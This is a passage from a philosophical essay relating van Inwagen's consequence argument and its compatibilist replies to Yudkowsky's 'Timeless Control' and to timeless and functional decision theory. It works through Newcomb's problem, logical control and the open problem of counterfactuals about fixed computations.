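Incompatibilists think that even the improved account gives the wrong meaning of "could". Their case for this is the consequence argument, which van Inwagen set out in his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*. His example is a judge, J, who keeps his hand down at time T, when raising it would have spared a condemned man. Let P₀ be the complete state of the world at some moment before J was born, L the laws of nature, and P the state of the world at T. In slightly simplified form, the version that *van Inwagen on Free Will* examines runs:

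1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If J had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. So if J could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false, he could have rendered L false, since P₀ was over before he was born.
6. J could not have rendered L false.
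7. So if determinism is true, J could not have raised his hand.

Lewis replied in 1981, in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", that "could have rendered false" has two meanings. J can render a law false in the strong sense if he can do something that itself breaks a law or causes a breach, and in the weak sense if he can do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken. Lewis thought that if the judge had raised his hand, there would have been a tiny breach of the laws just beforehand, perhaps a few neurons firing contrary to the laws. The raised hand would not have caused this breach, because the breach came first. So step 6 is false in the weak sense, and step 5 is false in the strong sense. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*, which defends Lewis, van Inwagen himself called Lewis's paper "the finest essay that has ever been written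 in defense of compatibilism".

In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Helen Beebee agrees with Lewis that free action does not require the power to perform miracles, but she argues that his view of laws can't rule out that we have that power. She would fix this with a broadly conditional account of abilities, on which what people can do depends on what they would do under certain conditions. She notes that incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts.

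Cian Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) argues instead that if the judge had raised his hand, the laws would have held and the past would have been different all the way back, though only very slightly different until shortly before T. A defender of this view can reject step 5 in the weak sense, because P₀, rather than the laws, would have been false.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that neither answer sounds right. We want to say that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the universe would have begun the same way. He shows why this matters with a choice between two bets. You are certain that determinism is true and that the universe began in state c. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. You should obviously take A. But if choosing differently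 means a different beginning, then someone about to take A should think, "If I took B instead, I would get $11." Someone about to take B should think that A would have paid nothing. A person who chooses by such counterfactuals takes B and collects $1. A similar bet on whether a miracle will occur raises the same problem for Lewis.

Gallow uses more than one causal graph. One has your choice and the beginning of the universe as separate variables with no arrow between them, so surgery on your choice doesn't change the beginning. Another does the same for your choice and the laws. No correct graph contains all three, because Gallow requires that a graph's variables be able to take any combination of values, and the beginning and the laws together fix the choice. We may therefore accept separately that a different choice would leave the beginning unchanged and that it would leave the laws unchanged,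 but we may not combine the two statements.

In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Wolfgang Schwarz raises eleven objections. One is that, on Gallow's theory, you should accept a bet on the laws of nature and a bet on how the universe began, but the theory gives no advice about a single bet that combines them. Another is that if we loosen the description of the laws slightly, the theory implies that betting against some past event would have prevented it. These are serious problems, and philosophers have no agreed answer to the puzzle.

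Yudkowsky's surgery raises the same puzzle in a milder form. Setting the judge's hand to "raised" deletes the rule that connects it to what came before, much like Lewis's small miracle. Since Yudkowsky regards counterfactuals as calculations on a diagram, he need not say that a law would really have been broken. But the calculation only gives what follows from a raised hand, whether or not the judge was able to raise it, so it can't show that he had the power van Inwagen denies him.

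### Starting from the choice instead of the past

In "Freedom from the Inside Out" (2002), published six years before "Timeless Control", the philosopher Carl Hoefer used the block universe to challenge the argument's treatment of the past. He relied on the fact that determinism also runs from the present to the past. In a block universe, no moment comes into existence first and determines the rest. He concluded that we can start with the action and treat it as a constraint on everything else, including the past. The constraint is weak, because an enormous number of microscopic histories are compatible with someone raising a hand.

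Yudkowsky uses the block universe more cautiously than Hoefer does. He accepts that the past causes the choice and insists only that the choice causes the future. Hoefer's version answers van Inwagen more directly, because it denies that our actions must simply conform to the exact state of the distant past. It also fits Ismael's later work on entropy and Dorr's slightly different histories. If the judge had raised his hand, every record of the past could have been the same, and the past would have differed in details that nobody ever noticed.

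Ismael's own reply to van Inwagen, in *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), also targets the laws. Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, explains that she treats determinism as a logical relation between states of the world, not a force that pushes one state into the next. We get the idea of being pushed from our own muscles and apply it to physics. On her view the laws are patterns in what happens, which includes our actions, rather than "iron rails" that events must follow.

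An incompatibilist can grant all this and still be unpersuaded. The judge didn't choose the microscopic details of the distant past and couldn't have known them. Even if they would have been different had he acted differently, it doesn't follow that they were up to him.

### Whether choice is an illusion

Incompatibilists can support their view with a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. A goddess who knows all the laws of nature and all the facts creates a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie is sane, thoughtful and acts on his own judgment, but many people feel that he is not free. The incompatibilist then argues that Bert, an ordinary man in a deterministic world, differs from Ernie only in that no goddess designed him, so Bert should not be free either.

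Yudkowsky describes the same kind of case but reaches the opposite verdict, that Lenin is still to blame even though an alien manufactured him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Bert and Ernie don't differ in any relevant way, we can just as well infer that Ernie is free because Bert is. We have ordinary evidence that Bert is free, and the story of the goddess may raise worries about being someone's puppet, which have nothing to do with determinism. This reply blocks the argument, but someone who was firmly convinced from the start that Ernie is unfree has no reason to change their mind.

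A commenter under *Timeless Control* argued that some future superintelligence could explain everything people do in terms of atoms, and that "control" would then "go poof". Yudkowsky answered that explaining something is different from explaining it away. Finding out what was really in the haunted mine showed that there were no gnomes, but rainbows still exist after optics explained them.

Control, as Yudkowsky defines it, is still real after physics explains it, just as a rainbow is. An explanation of the woman's decision in terms of atoms would include the atoms that made up her fear and pity, and if we left them out, the calculation would have the toddlers die. Some people also take "choice" to mean that she could have stayed on the pavement given exactly the same past and laws of nature. If determinism is true, she did not have that power.

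## How the essay is related to timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky had begun working on timeless decision theory (TDT) before he wrote "Timeless Control", though he didn't explain the theory in public until a year after the essay appeared. He had already mentioned in *Timeless Physics* that he thought of the lamp argument while working on the theory. In August 2009 he posted a short summary of TDT and wrote that he had been explaining its philosophical side on the blog without mentioning the theory, giving "Thou Art Physics" and "Timeless Control" as examples. These remarks don't show how much of the theory he had worked out by June 2008.

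However, the essay and the theory make different claims, and someone can accept the essay's claims but reject the theory's. Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference.

### Newcomb's problem

A woman faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put the million in box B if it expected her to leave box A behind, and otherwise left box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of being right 99 percent of the time. If that record holds for her, the average winnings are:

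- box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act whose effects you expect to be best, still recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has left and nothing she does now can put money in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

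Surgery on her act gives the same result. It sets the act to "one box" and cuts the arrow into it from her earlier state of mind. The predictor studied that earlier state, so box B stays as it was. Yudkowsky uses this kind of surgery in *Timeless Control* when he imagines altering an event at 7:00 am and recalculating what happens at 7:30. A causal decision theorist can agree with all of this and still take both boxes.

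### Putting the computation in the graph

In TDT, the surgery is on the output of a computation instead of on an event. Yudkowsky's 2009 summary explains why with an example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state of each calculator but haven't done the multiplication. You then know everything upstream of the two displays, so an ordinary causal graph implies that you can't learn anything about one display by reading the other. But if you hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will expect the Venus one to show it too.

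A shared physical past can't explain why the two displays are correlated, because you already know that past. You are uncertain about a mathematical result, so Yudkowsky adds a node for it, with arrows to both displays. The node also lets you reason from the displays back to the result. For example, if three slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, the product is probably 56,088.

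TDT treats decisions in the same way. The woman's deliberation is a computation whose output she doesn't know yet, and a predictor with an accurate model of her is in effect running the same computation. The rule is to choose the act A that maximizes

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is how much she values each one. The symbol □→ stands for surgery, so P is the probability of O after we set the computation's output to A. In Newcomb's problem, this changes both her act and the prediction. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so she takes one.

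Evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act you would be happiest to learn you had done, also recommends taking one box. It differs from TDT when an act is merely a symptom. In one example, a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist who enjoys smoking will refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. TDT permits her to smoke because the lesion does not compute her decision, so intervening on the decision does not change whether she has the lesion.

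Yudkowsky argues that Newcomb's problem and the smoking case differ even by the standards of CDT. Suppose a causal decision theorist could make a binding promise to take one box, before the predictor makes its prediction, or a binding promise not to smoke, before the cancer spreads. She would make the first promise, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second. This shows that one-boxers need not also give up smoking, but not that she should take one box if she made no promise, since by CDT's standards she should still take both.

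### What the 2010 paper adds

In his 2010 paper on TDT, Yudkowsky uses the ideas from "Timeless Control" to argue against CDT, with a breaking egg as his example instead of the lamp. People say you should take both boxes because your decision can't change what is in box B. He replies, as in the essay, that decisions determine outcomes but never change them, and he wants decision theorists to stop using the word "change".

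Yudkowsky applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem by the science writer Martin Gardner. In this version, box B is transparent and contains a large number, and you win the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it expected you to take box B alone. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could make a number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that no act of will can change your decision either, since your decision, like the number's primality, is the fixed result of a computation.

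This removes one bad reason for taking both boxes, but a causal decision theorist doesn't need the word either. She can say that her decision does not *cause* the contents of box B but does cause her to walk away with box A. That is a good reply on the essay's own terms, because the essay defines control as a causal relation.

The paper does more to resolve a tension in the essay. In "Timeless Control", Yudkowsky denies that anyone stands outside the Grand System, yet surgery normally means intervening on a causal graph from outside. A causal graph of the whole universe would include every experimenter, so nobody would be left outside it to intervene. TDT handles this by taking the agent's state at the start of her deliberation as given, which screens off whatever caused that state. It then performs the surgery on her output, the one thing she still has to work out.

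A fixed computation has only one output, so Yudkowsky accepts that all but one of the agent's options are logically impossible. She can consider the impossible options because she doesn't yet know which ones they are. He thinks a causal decision theorist is worse off, because she imagines the same computation giving one answer in her head and another in the predictor's model, and she could know that this is impossible.

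Yudkowsky also revises his view on testing counterfactuals. He still calls them untestable, but now argues that a follower of TDT can at least try the other option once and get the result she predicted. A causal decision theorist may be wrong even about the result of the option she chooses. Suppose the predictor has filled box B on 63 of 100 past occasions, and a third button takes both boxes and bets $100 that box B is full, which pays $500 if it is. If the causal decision theorist puts the chance at 63 percent, she expects the bet to earn 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen that she would take both boxes and left box B empty, so she will probably lose her $100.

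The causal decision theorist can avoid this mistake by working out beforehand what she will do, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He also gives her a test of her own, in which an outside force that the predictor didn't foresee presses a button for her. In that test, taking two boxes does beat taking one. Each side's test confirms that side's theory, so testing can't settle the dispute.

### Logical control

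Under the 2009 summary, someone asked whether TDT could handle an example from Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* appeared in 2006, in which you raise your hand because you want the universe a billion years ago to have been such that you would raise it now. Yudkowsky answered that it could. He described a function that calculates whether your hand goes up from the state of the universe a billion years ago. You could know that state without knowing the answer. The calculation contains your deliberation, so when you decide to raise your hand, you determine that the answer is "yes". Yudkowsky called this logical control, and "essentially the same idea as timeless control". He knew of nobody except Drescher who had accepted it.

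In both timeless control and logical control, a person is part of a fixed structure and determines some of what it contains. In timeless control, the person's decision causes what it determines, whereas in logical control it need not. One commenter objected that "control" suggests causation too strongly, and preferred to say that we have a *choice about* the output. Yudkowsky replied that "choose" suggests several possibilities, while "control" fits better with determinism. He allowed that it may be partly right to treat logical causes as only a convenient way to organize uncertainty. The commenter's wording is clearer, because using "control" for both relations hides the difference between them.

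Logical control also has limits that causal control does not. Another commenter imagined sending a perfect simulation of your mind away on a spaceship. While you and the simulation receive the same information, your decisions determine what it does, however far away it is. But if you learn something it doesn't, you can't use that knowledge to control it, so you can't use logical control to send it news.

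Drescher's example also suggests an unusual reply to van Inwagen's argument about the judge. The argument allows that the past or the laws would have been different if the judge had raised his hand. A third possibility is that the same past and laws would have led to a raised hand. This would require a mathematical truth to be different, and van Inwagen's argument assumes that nobody can control mathematical truths. The reply is only as good as our account of what would follow if a mathematical truth were different.

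### Who decides, and what they decide

Yudkowsky also used TDT as "hidden background" for his post about Lenin and the alien. In that post, two versions of a man named John, who start out slightly different, stand outside a burning orphanage, torn between fear and duty. One runs away and the other goes in and saves a toddler. Yudkowsky holds each version responsible for his own action. John's upbringing determines who is making the decision, and that person determines what to do. In TDT, this corresponds to taking the starting state as given and then applying surgery to the output.

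"My upbringing caused me to run in" and "my decision caused me to run in" can both be true. In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky points out that any asteroid large enough to reach the ground could have prevented the Kennedy assassination by hitting Lee Harvey Oswald, so it makes little sense to look for an event's single cause.

Yudkowsky asks what difference an alien creator could make if a person's present state screens off the creator's influence. An incompatibilist can accept that it does, because her complaint is that John had no say over the state he started in. In 2009 Yudkowsky claimed that TDT, added to his earlier posts, settles the question of free will without "a tiny trace of confusion". This is hard to accept because the theory gives a deterministic agent a way to choose between options, while the incompatibilist wants to know whether such an agent deserves blame.

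### What functional decision theory keeps

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented functional decision theory (FDT) as a successor to TDT. An agent who follows FDT asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares list Drescher's book and Yudkowsky's 2010 paper among the works with similar ideas, but they don't list "Timeless Control".

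"Functional Decision Theory" uses the term *subjunctive dependence* instead of logical control. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, even if neither affects the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies what a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output. But if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other.

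Their diagnosis of CDT resembles the essay's diagnosis of the Determinator. They adapt an old story in which Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay, or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. He values his life at $1,000,000, but Death will be in whichever city he chooses, so he should stay and save the money. If he follows CDT, he imagines moving while Death's plans stay the same, so whichever city he expects to be in, the other looks safer. Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it to choose the city would give him a 50 percent chance of survival. He declines, because he already has at least that chance in the scenarios he imagines.

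The Determinator's graph has no arrow from choice to outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares think causal decision theory also leaves out a connection, the one between the decision procedure and the prediction. Causal decision theorists accept the arrow from choice to outcome, but they deny that the connection between procedure and prediction should guide a choice, because the choice doesn't cause the prediction.

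Defenders of CDT also say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. One could equally invent a predictor who rewards anyone who always picks the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what you will choose, however you come to choose it. They could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals, but they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, a rule that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent depends only on actions, yet it is still rigged against FDT.

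### If a computation had a different output

The main objection to both theories is that nobody has defined what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,336 in every possible world. If the woman's decision function outputs "one box", that output is just as necessary, yet to apply FDT she must consider what would happen if it output "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such counterfactuals FDT's "main drawback" compared with CDT.

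She can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different function. The predictor has modelled the function she actually uses, so she would have to imagine a prediction based on that function behaving differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast depends on her decision, and people already answer such questions fairly well.

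The comparison with mathematicians works best while she is still deciding. Once she has taken one box, she knows what her function outputs, so she is no longer uncertain about anything when she says "if I had taken both". This isn't a serious problem for the theory, since its purpose is to guide decisions. A harder case is the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Under FDT, she should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million in box B. She has to reason that if she took both, box B would probably have been empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people inclined to take both boxes will find box B empty 99 times in 100. That is a strong reason to want to be someone who would leave the $1,000, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason to leave it once she can see the million.

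Another problem is how to determine which computations depend on which. Drescher's post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) opens by quoting Yudkowsky's instruction to treat your choice as also settling other computations "dependent on" yours. But logic alone does not determine the direction of dependence. Let N be 1 if the woman's computation outputs "one box" and 0 if it outputs "two boxes". Let D be the trillionth binary digit of π, and let E be 1 if N and D differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these determine the third. If N had been different, we could keep D and change E, or keep E and change D. Everyone would keep the digit of π, but the equations allow either choice. Experiments can help us determine the direction of dependence between physical causes and effects, but nobody can experiment on π.

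An alternative is to replace the arrows with inference. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky discusses a proposal of this kind by Drescher, in which an agent picks the action from which it can infer the results it likes best. The difficulty is that if an agent can prove that it will take one box, then "I take both" contradicts what it knows, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

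These objections mostly don't apply to "Timeless Control". It performs surgery on events such as dropping a glass, and a world in which the glass stays in someone's hand is consistent as long as the past or the laws can differ slightly.

It may also be possible to keep FDT's advice without logical control. The blog post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* presents the same recommendations as cooperation with your past self. On that view, the woman leaves the $1,000 because her earlier self would have wanted to commit her to doing so. She doesn't need to think she determines what the predictor did.

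### Controlling the past

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts the stranger conclusion. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that receive exactly the same inputs, so each does whatever the other does, even if they are light-years apart. Each program does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Carlsmith concludes that if you were one of these programs, you could write on your twin's whiteboard by writing on your own. He thinks you can "control" events in the past in the same sense, and he calls this a "wild and disorienting fact".

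Soares describes it differently in *Notes on can you control the past*. He doesn't think that he, as a whole person, can control the past. A predictor's model may well contain the procedure he uses on a simple problem, such as whether to take one box, even though it doesn't contain everything about him. He thinks this procedure controls the future of each place where it runs. In Newcomb's problem, it runs first in the predictor's model, and the predictor fills the box. It runs again in the woman's head, and she reaches for box B.

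This is closer to "Timeless Control" than Carlsmith's version is, because every effect comes after its cause. But it makes the procedure the controller, not the woman. In "Thou Art Physics", Yudkowsky could say that she does whatever her desires and plans do, because they are parts of her. The copy in the predictor's model isn't part of her, so he can't use that argument to show that *she* put the million in the box.
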